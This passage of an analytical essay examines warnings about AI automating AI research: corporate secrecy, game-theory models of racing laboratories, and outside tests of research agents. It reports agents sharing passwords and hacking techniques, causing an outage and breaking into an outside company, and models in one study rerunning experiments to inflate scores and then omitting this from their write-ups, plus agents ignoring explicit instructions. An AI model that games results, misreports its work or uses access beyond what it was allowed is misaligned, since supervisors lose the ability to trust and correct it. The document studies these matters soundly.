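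Outside tests can also produce discouraging results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concluded from early evidence on a test called InnovationEval that AI cannot yet do so. A competitor who believed this might spend less on research agents, or work harder to make them good enough. The result bears on whether AI can do this work, which developers' usage figures do not settle.

Some people measure this ability for reasons other than warning about it. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark from the chip and AI analysts SemiAnalysis, covers eleven fields where the firm expects advanced AI to earn the most, including finance, chip design and recursive self-improvement. The best model scored only 12 per cent on the whole benchmark. Investors would have heard that automated research could be very profitable even if everyone who fears it had kept quiet.

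### If a company automated its research in secret

General warnings are redundant only as long as developers keep making their own announcements. OpenAI has promised to continue reporting, but nobody can enforce that promise yet, and Kokotajlo expects that the first company to build AGI will hide it for some months.

Once its agents had become excellent researchers, a company might say less for reasons besides fear of rivals and regulators. It could gain more by using its best models for its own research than by selling them. An announcement might also attract foreign spies or lead its own government to take over the work, and the government might want the secret kept for military reasons.

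AI workers could make secrecy easier. Szilárd's attempts at secrecy failed partly because physicists in Paris and New York could decide for themselves what to publish. A company can read everything its agents write, erase their memories and stop them from leaving. A few senior scientists might direct thousands of agents, while the company moved junior staff to other projects to avoid layoffs that would attract attention. It could also use AI to monitor employees' computers for signs of a leak.

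Agents don't currently keep secrets reliably, though. Clark says OpenAI's agents turned an internal software store into a message board, where they shared passwords and hacking techniques. They overloaded the store and caused an outage, and agents later broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. A company hiding a large number of agents would have to prevent such incidents as well as stop its staff from talking.

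The data centres would also be hard to hide, because they are visible from space and use enormous amounts of electricity. But a building full of chips looks much the same from outside whether it serves customers or runs research agents, and the company could build most of the data centres before the secret phase began. An analyst with good enough figures might notice that the company had far more computing power than its public products needed.

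Money is probably a bigger obstacle. Investors like to see growing numbers of users, which a secret product cannot have. The company could keep selling weaker models, or let a few trading firms pay heavily for restricted access to better ones. Private investors have financed very large projects before, including Australia's Gorgon gas project, which cost about $54 billion. A secret push might be feasible if it cost between $10 billion and $100 billion, though that range is little more than a guess. It would be much harder to raise anything like OpenAI's $1.4 trillion without telling investors what it was for.

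Other objections are that companies may need customer data to train their best models, and that foreign intelligence services would probably find out anyway, in which case secrecy would mainly keep the information from the public and legislators. Years of complete secrecy therefore seem unlikely. A few months of partial secrecy are much easier to imagine, and they could matter a great deal if AI research were speeding up quickly. The company would do better to keep publishing ordinary usage figures and leave out its most important result than to stop publishing altogether, because silence can itself reveal a secret, as it did when Flyorov inferred that a bomb project existed from the lack of fission papers in physics journals.

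In that situation a leak could tell everyone something new. Suppose a rival's managers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a company has fully automated its research, and a legislator thinks there is a 2 per cent chance. An employee then leaks evidence that is 20 times as likely to appear if the company has done so as if it has not. The managers' estimate rises to 69 per cent and the legislator's to 29 per cent. If the company had already announced its success and left the managers 95 per cent sure, the same leak would have raised their estimate only to 99.7 per cent. Secrecy therefore makes the leak much more useful to the legislator, but also much more likely to make the rival speed up.

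A claim without evidence would do less to warn the public and less to inform competitors. People have heard so many exaggerated stories about AI that they might dismiss an employee who wrote only that an intelligence explosion had begun. With a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the post would raise the managers' estimate from 10 per cent to 14. To convince people, the employee would probably need internal correspondence, or logs of the agents doing research. But logs that prove what the agents can do may also show how the company got them to do it, which would make the warning a data hazard. The employee could reduce that risk by showing the logs to a regulator or a trusted evaluator, who could confirm the claim without publishing them.

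### Sharing internal models with rivals

One proposal, internal model transparency, would make this kind of secrecy illegal. A developer that starts using a model internally would also have to let researchers at other developers use it. Those researchers would not get the model's weights or details of how it was trained.

The aim is to weaken the incentive to automate research. A company with the best coding agents can use them to build better models for science, finance or any other field, so rivals that don't automate risk falling behind in all of them. Companies already guard this advantage. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models because OpenAI's staff were using Anthropic's coding tool before GPT-5's launch. If rivals could use the same agents, a company would gain less from building them. It might prefer to let someone else pay for that work and spend its own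 money on better data.

The plan could easily backfire at first. Companies that had fallen behind would suddenly have much better tools, which could speed up the whole field and make the race closer. Coding agents also earn a lot of money from ordinary customers, so developers would still want to build them. A regulator would have to decide which companies qualified for access, and stop developers from offering a weakened version or charging a prohibitive price. A rule that covered only American companies would leave Chinese ones free to automate in private. An agreement between the United States and China might be easier to check than most, because each side would mainly have to verify that the models it received were the ones the other side used.

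AI 2040, a plan from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, goes further and would have developers publish every algorithmic innovation immediately. Leaks could then reveal few secrets about methods, but anyone with enough chips could use those methods. The plan relies on an international agreement to control data centres and training.

Internal model transparency would let competitors find out whether a model could do research and measure how much it sped up their own. An outside warning could then tell them very little. Legislators and the public would not learn this automatically, because the basic rule gives access only to other developers. The proposal allows extending access to independent evaluators such as METR, who could test the models for dangers their makers missed. If those evaluators were free to publish, their warnings would reach legislators after competitors had tried the models.

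## What models of competing laboratories say about publishing a warning

When a company hears a warning, it has to guess how its competitors will react. Before issuing one, it also has to guess what they will infer from it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, can address both problems. Its main tool is the equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody would want to change their own choice if everyone else kept theirs.

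Four game-theory models bear on warnings about AI. Their players are all laboratories, firms or development teams, with no professors, journalists or independent evaluators. Two of the models examine what happens when competitors learn more about each other, and nobody in them issues a warning.

### Knowing who is ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

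A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e=1$ a team would find a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations. In the first, teams know nobody's capability, including their own. In the second, each team knows only its own, and in the third, everyone knows everything. The first may sound odd, but they thought it close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what staff and resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

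| | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability matters more, high enmity ($\mu=2$, $e=1$) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Capability matters less, lower enmity ($\mu=1$, $e=0.5$) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, because each has an even chance of winning without cutting corners, and cutting them would put a win at risk. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose and takes more risks. When all capabilities are public, the risk depends on the gap between the teams, because a leader gives up safety to stay ahead of a close runner-up but can be careful when it is far ahead.

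These results depend heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a weaker competitor sometimes wins. In its model, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, unless small leads nearly always decide the race. Ignorance is still never more dangerous than private knowledge.

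One of their historical examples is Nikita Khrushchev's 1957 claim that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", which was partly meant to persuade the United States that it could not catch up. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States sped up its own missile production. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. A developer that exaggerates its progress on automated research could provoke its rivals in the same way. An outsider who exposed the exaggeration might calm them, but rivals who discover that a race is close may also cut corners.

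### A warning that gives away progress

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) presents the model closest to the question of outside warnings. The paper was prompted by Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview and started a project to help defenders fix the software. Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

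Ding points out that public records can't show whether this announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. There is better evidence that laboratories react to news of progress in general. OpenAI reported that it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough.

In Ding's model, Laboratory A privately learns whether a safety test has produced verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. It also knows whether its research is advanced and how much it would cost to prepare a warning. If it has evidence, it can publish a warning or stay silent, but it cannot fake evidence. A warning lets outside defenders take precautions. It doesn't directly reveal A's progress, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced laboratories, so a competitor can infer that A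 is more likely to be advanced.

That competitor, Laboratory B, then either keeps to its planned pace or speeds up. Its gain from speeding up is

$$v_t - c - hr$$

Here $v_t$ is the commercial value of moving early, which is higher if A is advanced ($v_H$) than if it is not ($v_L$). Speeding up costs $c$. If the hazard is real ($r=1$ rather than 0), it also brings an extra risk worth $h$. After a warning, B therefore wants to speed up only if it thinks the probability that A is advanced is at least

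$$u = \frac{c+h-v_L}{v_H-v_L}$$

A gains $b$ from a warning but spends effort preparing it. If B speeds up, A also loses $K_H$ when A is advanced and a smaller amount, $K_L$, when it isn't, because an advanced laboratory's lead is more valuable.

In Ding's numerical example, $v_H=10$, $v_L=0$ and $c=h=3$, so B's threshold is 60 per cent. Of the laboratories with dangerous findings, 70 per cent are advanced. The losses are $K_H=3$ and $K_L=1$, the benefit of warning is $b=4$, and the cost of preparing a warning is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 12.

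Suppose first that B never reacts to warnings. A would then warn whenever the cost was below 4, whether or not A was advanced. Advanced laboratories would issue 70 per cent of warnings, which is above B's threshold, so B would want to react after all.

If B always reacted, an advanced laboratory would warn only if the cost was below 1, and a less advanced one only if it was below 3. Only 44 per cent of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, so B would no longer gain by reacting.

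The only stable outcome is for B to react some of the time. This is called a mixed equilibrium. B speeds up with probability $x = b/b^\dagger$, as long as $b$ is below $b^\dagger$. With $q$ as the 70 per cent share of advanced laboratories among those with dangerous findings,

$$b^\dagger = K_H + \frac{(1-q)\,u\,(K_H-K_L)}{q-u} = 3 + \frac{0.3 \times 0.6 \times 2}{0.1} = 6.6$$

So B speeds up after $4/6.6$, or about 61 per cent, of warnings. Advanced laboratories publish 18 per cent of their dangerous findings and the others publish 28 per cent. Exactly 60 per cent of warnings then come from advanced laboratories, which leaves B indifferent between speeding up and keeping its pace. This can be realistic even if B doesn't choose at random. Ding gets a similar pattern when competitors have different costs, so that some react to a given warning and others don't.

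A warning can still make everyone safer. In the example, defenders reduce the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, but B raises it by 4 points if B speeds up. B speeds up 61 per cent of the time, so each warning lowers the probability by about 0.6 points on average.

Ding also proves more generally that if A's only reward for warning is a lower chance of an accident that would harm A too, voluntary warnings always reduce accident risk on balance. A knows that B may speed up, which would also endanger A, so it will accept the drawbacks of publishing only if it expects the defenders to lower the risk by more than B raises it.

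This guarantee may not hold if a warning protects A's own users, but B endangers other people by speeding up and A ignores their losses. It also doesn't ensure that any laboratory will publish a warning. When $b$ is small, there is a second equilibrium in which laboratories stay silent because they expect B to treat any warning as a sign of progress. Ding gives technical reasons for thinking this outcome less plausible.

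### Rewards and private channels

A government could pay laboratories to report dangers, but if the payment were large, the guarantee would no longer hold, because a laboratory might publish a warning even when it expected the warning to increase the risk. The table uses the same example but varies the outside reward.

| Outside reward | Warnings after which B speeds up | Change in accident probability, all evaluations |
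|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | −0.020 points |
| 1.725 | 37.5% | −0.039 points |
| 3.25 (the case above) | 61% | −0.024 points |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 points |

The changes are small because only a fifth of evaluations find a danger, and laboratories keep most of those findings to themselves. A modest reward helps because it leads laboratories to publish more warnings. With a larger reward, the harm from B's reactions outweighs the benefit of the extra warnings.

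An official who checked only the published warnings could miss this. In the first three rows, 60 per cent of warnings come from advanced laboratories, so the warnings would look much the same even as B reacted to them more and more often.

An alarming announcement can also bring a company customers or investors. When it does, the company's decision to publish is weaker evidence that the warning does more good than harm. Altman's remark about marketing is therefore relevant to whether Anthropic's warning was safe to publish, even if everything in the warning was true.

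In the example, the total reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large if A can also report to defenders without B finding out, even though a private report reaches fewer defenders and lowers the accident probability by only 2 percentage points instead of 3. Advanced laboratories then make about a third of their reports privately, and B speeds up after only 8 per cent of public warnings, down from 61 per cent.

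B reacts so rarely to public warnings because advanced laboratories can now report privately instead. If it reacted more often, they would all do so, and public warnings would come only from laboratories that B has no reason to chase. This depends on the private channel not leaking, which is hard to ensure if many defenders need to know.

The example also assumes that B can catch up with A. Ding notes that if B had no hope of doing so, news of A's progress would discourage it instead. The model fits software vulnerabilities better than automated AI research. Engineers can fix a vulnerability within days, but a warning about companies automating their own research would have to work through legislation or the companies' own precautions, which would probably be slower and less certain.

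### Warnings that rivals suspect of exaggeration

In Ding's model, laboratory B never doubts the danger, because laboratory A can publish only verified evidence. In practice, evidence of a future danger is usually easier to dispute. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 conference paper, covers the case where rivals suspect that a warning exaggerates the risk.

The model has two competing laboratories, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each sees its own evidence and whatever its rival discloses. Each decides whether to share its evidence and whether to undertake a safety project, which could reduce the risk but may make the laboratory fall behind in the race.

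A laboratory that wants its rival to slow down has a reason to publish only its most frightening results. Suppose a safe system would fail any one test 10 per cent of the time and a dangerous system 40 per cent. If the laboratory had named a single test in advance, a failure would be four times as likely with a dangerous system as with a safe one. But if it ran ten independent tests and published only a failure, a dangerous system would be only about one and a half times as likely to give it one to publish, because a safe system would usually fail at least one of the ten too. A rival that suspects such selection should give the warning much less weight, even if the reported failure is real.

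In the model, a laboratory that discloses evidence selectively to make a warning look more severe can destroy trust in shared evidence. According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. But such a rival also needs the warning least, because it might soon have found the same thing on its own.

The other main result is a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis means that a system stays in its old state after the conditions that produced it have changed. Here, both laboratories fear falling behind, so they demand so much evidence before acting that even a compelling warning doesn't get them to act together. Better evidence alone won't help much if the laboratories hold back because of what they would lose by acting.

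Combining this model with Ding's suggests a worse possibility, in which a competitor believes the progress is real but dismisses the danger. In Ding's example, a laboratory that saw no extra risk in speeding up would have a threshold of 30 per cent instead of 60. With the same benefit of 4 for warning, it would speed up after every warning. This worry may be realistic, because a competitor's managers can easily accept that a model is very capable while telling themselves that their own version would be safe.

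### When faster news spoils a slowdown

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) tried to work out why in *Racing to Ruin*.

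In their model, two firms each decide when to stop developing a technology, and neither can restart after stopping. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. As long as either firm keeps advancing the frontier, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know the other is rational, they stop by a definite point. Beyond that point, a firm that stops can count on its rival to do the same. If news of a stop travels slowly, racing forever can become an equilibrium, because a firm that stops may fall far behind before its rival reacts.

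Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is of a type that will never stop. "Trust" is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational. "Transparency" is how quickly a firm notices that its rival has stopped, and does not refer to publishing warnings.

The firms can both stop on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. When firms find out sooner whether a rival has stopped, stopping first becomes more attractive, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also becomes more tempting to break an agreement to stop together, because a firm can keep going until it sees that its rival has stopped, and only then stop itself.

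In this example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. The table gives the value of each choice to a firm in multiples of its current profit per period, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's equations and illustrative parameters. The second and third columns assume that a rational rival keeps to the agreed date.

| Average delay before a firm notices a stop | Stop on the agreed date | Keep going until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first | Race forever |
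|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 periods | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1.7 periods | 1.51 | 1.56 | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 periods | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

An early stop is impossible when the average delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 periods. With a delay of 3.3 periods, a firm does best to keep the agreement, so an early stop is possible, although racing forever is also an equilibrium. At 1.7 periods, a firm does better by waiting to check than by keeping the agreement. Both firms would wait, and neither gains by stopping first, so they race until disaster. At 0.5 periods, a firm gains by stopping first, so an early stop is possible again.

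Even then, a stop isn't guaranteed. At this level of trust, Fudenberg and Koh's results show only that two rational firms will race forever at most about 30 per cent of the time if news is instant. That limit is much higher if news is substantially delayed, and it falls quickly as trust increases.

Clark took the paper as support for "trust, but verify" and compared it to nuclear arms control. That is a reasonable lesson, but limited verification could leave firms that barely trust each other worse off than no verification. It would help them only if it were very fast or if they trusted each other more.

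### When the sender has no laboratory

All of these results concern firms with a stake in the race, so applying them to an outside warning is an inference. It is safest where a model already includes a case resembling an outsider.

In Ding's model, a warning reveals a laboratory's progress only because dangerous findings are more common in advanced laboratories. A professor who argues from general principles that automated research could get out of control would write the same article whether or not Laboratory A was advanced. In the example, B might then think there was a 10 per cent chance that A was advanced, with or without the article. Speeding up would be worth −2 to B if there was no hazard and −5 once the professor had established one. The article would therefore give B a reason to hold back without giving it a reason to hurry.

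B may also have learned about A's progress from A's own announcements. If B is sure that A is advanced, speeding up is worth 7 without the hazard and 4 with it. B would speed up in either case, so the professor's article could not cause it to speed up, but the article would not slow B down either. This supports the redundancy argument for a competitor that has already made its decision.

The hazard returns if the outsider has evidence about a particular company. Suppose an academic team tests a company's model and finds it can do research that competitors thought was years away. The team has no lead to protect, so it has less reason than the company to suppress the result. A competitor would therefore not discount the team's report the way B discounts A's voluntary warnings. The report could be a stronger signal of progress than if the company had published the same finding itself.

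Ding's guarantee about voluntary warnings might partly apply to outsiders. A professor would also suffer in a disaster, and one who gained nothing else from publishing would have a reason to stay silent if the warning seemed likely to increase the risk. But predicting how competitors would react is harder for a professor than for a company that deals with them every day. Outsiders can also gain fame, donations or clients from a warning. An investment firm named after Aschenbrenner's essay followed its publication, so his decision to publish isn't good evidence that the essay reduced the risk.

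An outsider can also change what companies believe about the danger itself. Armstrong and colleagues' model excludes this, because its teams already know how their precautions affect the chance of disaster. In *Racing to Ruin*, a higher risk makes firms stop sooner. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found something similar in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later model in which firms can slow down and speed up again. Firms race when the risk is low and may either race or hold back when it is intermediate. When the risk is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study. If companies underestimate the danger, a convincing warning could therefore do good, whoever it came from.

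There are two reasons to doubt that this would always work. One comes from an extension of *Racing to Ruin* in which the risk continues after the firms stop, because the technology they have built is still dangerous. A firm then stops once the proportional gain in profit from a further step falls to

$$\frac{\lambda'}{r+\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the current risk of disaster, $\lambda'$ is how much the next step adds to it, and $r$ is how heavily the firm discounts the future. If $r=0.1$ and $\lambda'=0.05$, a firm facing a risk of 0.1 would stop when the gain fell to 25 per cent. At a risk of 0.4 it would carry on until the gain fell to 10 per cent. Firms that already expect a disaster have little future profit left to protect. A warning that the situation is nearly hopeless might therefore encourage them to continue, while a warning that the next step is especially dangerous would give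 them a reason to stop.

The second reason is that a company may think the danger comes mainly from its rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a "warning shot", an AI disaster that falls short of catastrophe. In a race where the winner takes nearly everything, such an accident changes little unless it leads to new rules, such as liability for harm, that alter what the companies stand to gain. If each company trusts itself more than its rival, the accident can even speed up the race. Altman reasoned similarly in 2015, when he concluded that someone other than Google should build advanced AI first. If a real accident might not slow such a company down, an article probably wouldn't either. An article might do more good by persuading legislators to change the rules.

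### When the sender is an evaluator

An evaluator with inside access has no product in the race but may know as much about a company's progress as its own staff. In Ding's model, this combination is dangerous if the evaluator publishes everything. Ding considers a case in which mandatory auditing makes a dangerous finding public, whether or not the laboratory agrees. A competitor would then put the chance that the laboratory is advanced at the full 70 per cent. Because this is above the competitor's threshold of 60 per cent, the competitor would always speed up.

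In the example, each finding that an evaluator published this way would raise the accident probability by 1 percentage point, because the competitor adds 4 points and the defenders remove only 3. If the evaluator told only the defenders, and they could remove 2 points, the same finding would lower the probability by 2 points. Publishing would be better if it led to much stronger precautions, or if competitors already knew how advanced the laboratory was. An evaluator could therefore tell the defenders first and publish after they had acted, leaving out details that reveal how advanced the laboratory's research is.

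Evaluators have a clearer advantage when rivals suspect a laboratory of exaggerating. An evaluator who chooses the tests in advance and reports all the results removes the suspicion that the laboratory has shown only the frightening ones. Competitors and legislators who cannot repeat the tests would then have better reason to believe the results. This works only if the evaluator is free to choose the tests and report everything, since a company that controls either the tests or the report can still select the evidence.

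Evaluators could also help companies keep an agreement to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, which lets it build a larger lead before its rival can respond. The longer the rival's response is delayed, the harder it is to sustain a slowdown. An evaluator who promptly reported that a company had broken its limits would shorten that delay without having to describe how the company's AI models worked.

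*Racing to Ruin* gives a reason for caution, because somewhat faster news can tempt firms that distrust each other to wait and check. But an evaluator might also increase trust, for example by confirming that a company has made binding preparations to stop. In the middle row of the table, where the agreement fails, trust would only have to rise from about 8 per cent to just under 10 to make an early stop possible again. That margin depends on the parameters of one illustration, and nobody should expect it to hold for real companies. Still, the example suggests that an evaluator could do more for a slowdown by confirming that each company would keep its word than by reporting a little faster on whether it had.

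## Whether outside sources make the developers' claims more believable

OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that it had an automated research intern was strong evidence of what the company wants. It had named the goal ten months earlier, and Altman had called the intern and the researcher planned for 2028 the "core thrust of our research program", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. The announcement was much weaker evidence that OpenAI had succeeded, because the company chose the goal and the date, defined "intern", measured the result itself and stood to gain from a good one. The claim may be true, but outsiders would still have reason to want an independent test.

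### Warnings that double as advertising

A developer's warnings about its own product might deserve more trust than its boasts, since people rarely say things against their own interest unless they believe them. Admitting that a product is dangerous usually hurts the developer because it invites regulation, worries customers and gives critics something to quote.

The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* argues that warnings about AI also serve as boasts. In January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on risks ranging from rogue AI systems to extreme concentration of wealth. Seventeen days later Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation. The article calls the essay "a pitch deck too", because investors like to hear that a technology is the most consequential in history and that the company asking for their money is the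 responsible one. On the same day in May, Axios reported Clark's forecast of AI that builds its own successor and the Financial Times reported Anthropic's plans to raise tens of billions more.

The timing of Anthropic's warnings is a weak reason for suspicion, because the company has raised money so often that almost anything it published would have come close to a funding round or a filing. *When AI builds itself*, for example, appeared days after the company filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, as Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* pointed out. The content of the warnings is a better reason. Only a company with a very capable product can plausibly warn that the product may soon design its own successor, so issuing the warning makes the company look good.

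OpenAI disclosed that its agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, which it would probably have left out if it were only advertising. A specific failure of control is more believable than a general statement about how powerful the technology is, because a company has less to gain from inventing it.

Anthropic's share prospectus is harder to judge. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", and the company said in its prospectus in early November that it "may imminently meet" that threshold (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Companies risk lawsuits if a prospectus misleads investors, so Anthropic had good reason not to make this up. But lawyers also list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, and many investors would see this one as a reason to buy.

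The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's June proposal for a possible slowdown was genuine. He also thought the company's coding figures showed a helpful technology rather than "a great leap". The objections are separate because Amodei could be insincere about slowing down and still be right about how fast AI research is moving. A suspect motive makes his claims weaker evidence, but it doesn't make them more likely to be false.

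The same applies to policy. When Amodei proposed legislation for frontier developers in November 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for instance through rules that a large company can afford and a start-up can't. Amodei could be right about the danger while proposing rules that happen to suit Anthropic. An expert with no stake in the company might confirm the danger and still reject the rules.

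### Why a source has to be able to say no

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that OpenAI has a system that meets its own definition of an intern. OpenAI would announce success 95 per cent of the time if it had such a system, and might still do so 60 per cent of the time if it didn't, because the definition leaves room for interpretation and the deadline has arrived. The announcement has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, so it raises the legislator's estimate from 50 to 61 per cent.

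An independent laboratory now tests the system on tasks that it chose in advance. Suppose a system that meets the definition would pass 80 per cent of the time and a weaker one 10 per cent. If the system passes, the odds become

$$\frac{0.50}{0.50} \times \frac{0.95}{0.60} \times \frac{0.80}{0.10} \approx 12.7$$

which is a probability of 93 per cent. If it fails, the last ratio is 0.20/0.90 instead, and the probability drops to 26 per cent.

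| What the legislator has learned | Belief that OpenAI has an intern |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| OpenAI announces success | 61% |
| OpenAI does not announce success by the deadline | 11% |
| OpenAI announces success and the system passes the test | 93% |
| OpenAI announces success and the system fails the test | 26% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why the announcement has so little effect. The legislator expected to hear it in most cases, whether or not it was true. The legislator would have learned much more if OpenAI had missed the deadline without announcing success, because a company with a working intern would rarely stay silent. The test is informative because the chance of a pass was about 53 per cent after the announcement, so the legislator could not predict the result.

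A source therefore adds most when it could have disagreed with the developers' claim, and being outside the company doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a commentator would endorse the claim 95 per cent of the time if it were true and 90 per cent if it were false. That endorsement would raise the legislator's belief only from 61 per cent to 63. Legislators likewise learn little from someone who sounds the alarm at every announcement or someone who dismisses every announcement as hype.

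The test must also match the claim. Suppose the laboratory set a much harder task, which a real intern would pass 15 per cent of the time and a weaker system 5 per cent. A failure would lower the legislator's belief only from 61 per cent to 59. This is a serious problem with the best outside studies, which mostly test harder things than OpenAI's definition requires.

### Asking AI to invent a training method

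Owen tested whether AI could discover a new way to train AI. For comparison, he used a recent technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The two main models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had never seen the paper describing it. Each got 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and had to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one, doing everything itself from having the idea to analysing the results.

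On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. When Owen compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains made outside the rules, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The models' own accounts were much more favorable. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look good, and their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were.

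Newer models did better, partly because they probably had the SDPO paper in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without crediting the source. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. Even with the paper's text, which Owen provided, Fable 5 could not match the original result.

OpenAI's intern only has to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, so Sol's failure to invent a method matters mainly for the 2028 target. The follow-up tests are more relevant to the intern, because turning a published method into working code is about as well defined as research tasks get. The models still fell short, but they had no human supervisor to correct them, and the tests covered only one technique. The misleading write-ups may be the bigger worry for anyone who employs such an intern, because a supervisor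 who has to check every result saves much less time.

### Asking AI to answer a research question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents broader questions and had experts grade the answers. Some developers have tested AI-written papers by submitting them to conferences, but conference reviews are inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only those that are accepted, which creates the same selection problem as publishing only the most frightening safety tests.

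Kirgis and colleagues instead found two teams who had submitted papers to NeurIPS but not yet published them. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got each team's research question, six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, credits for renting chips, and web access. Members of the original teams then graded the resulting papers as they would conference submissions.

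On a scale from 1 to 6, the papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections. The agents' first ideas were similar to the original teams', but the agents dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, so lack of money wasn't the problem.

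The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix one software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven coauthors who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The finding is more credible because it went against what most of them expected.

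Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents hid or misrepresented results, whereas both of Owen's main models inflated theirs. The agents in the Kirgis study may have had less incentive to misreport results because they had to persuade a reader and could not simply raise a score.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample, although GPT-5.6 Sol made most of the same mistakes when it attempted one of the questions. An expert might dispute the exact scores, but both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without a review.

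The study's results are encouraging for the engineering part of OpenAI's intern claim, but mixed on whether agents can work under direction. The agents worked for days with very little help, which is most of what OpenAI says an intern can do. But they also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore and how often to seek reviews, which an intern should follow. The study is more discouraging about the 2028 target, because the agents failed at deciding which evidence would answer the question and when to start again.

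Two other outside tests, both from November 2026, showed similar weaknesses. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's main measure, the length of tasks that models can complete, kept growing exponentially for some kinds of work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) of METR also reported that progress on such work is getting harder to measure. In the other test, agents had twelve hours and powerful chips for each of 25 research challenges, and had to devise their own experiments and measures of success. All five models fell below the target, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026).

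These results largely agree with the developers' own reports, in which people still chose the direction of the research. The outside tests make the companies' more modest claims easier to believe, but give little support to the idea that a fully automated researcher is close. The test results could soon be outdated, though, because OpenAI was already using GPT-6 Astra in its research in August, and most of the models in Owen's and Kirgis's studies were older.

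### What researchers say anonymously

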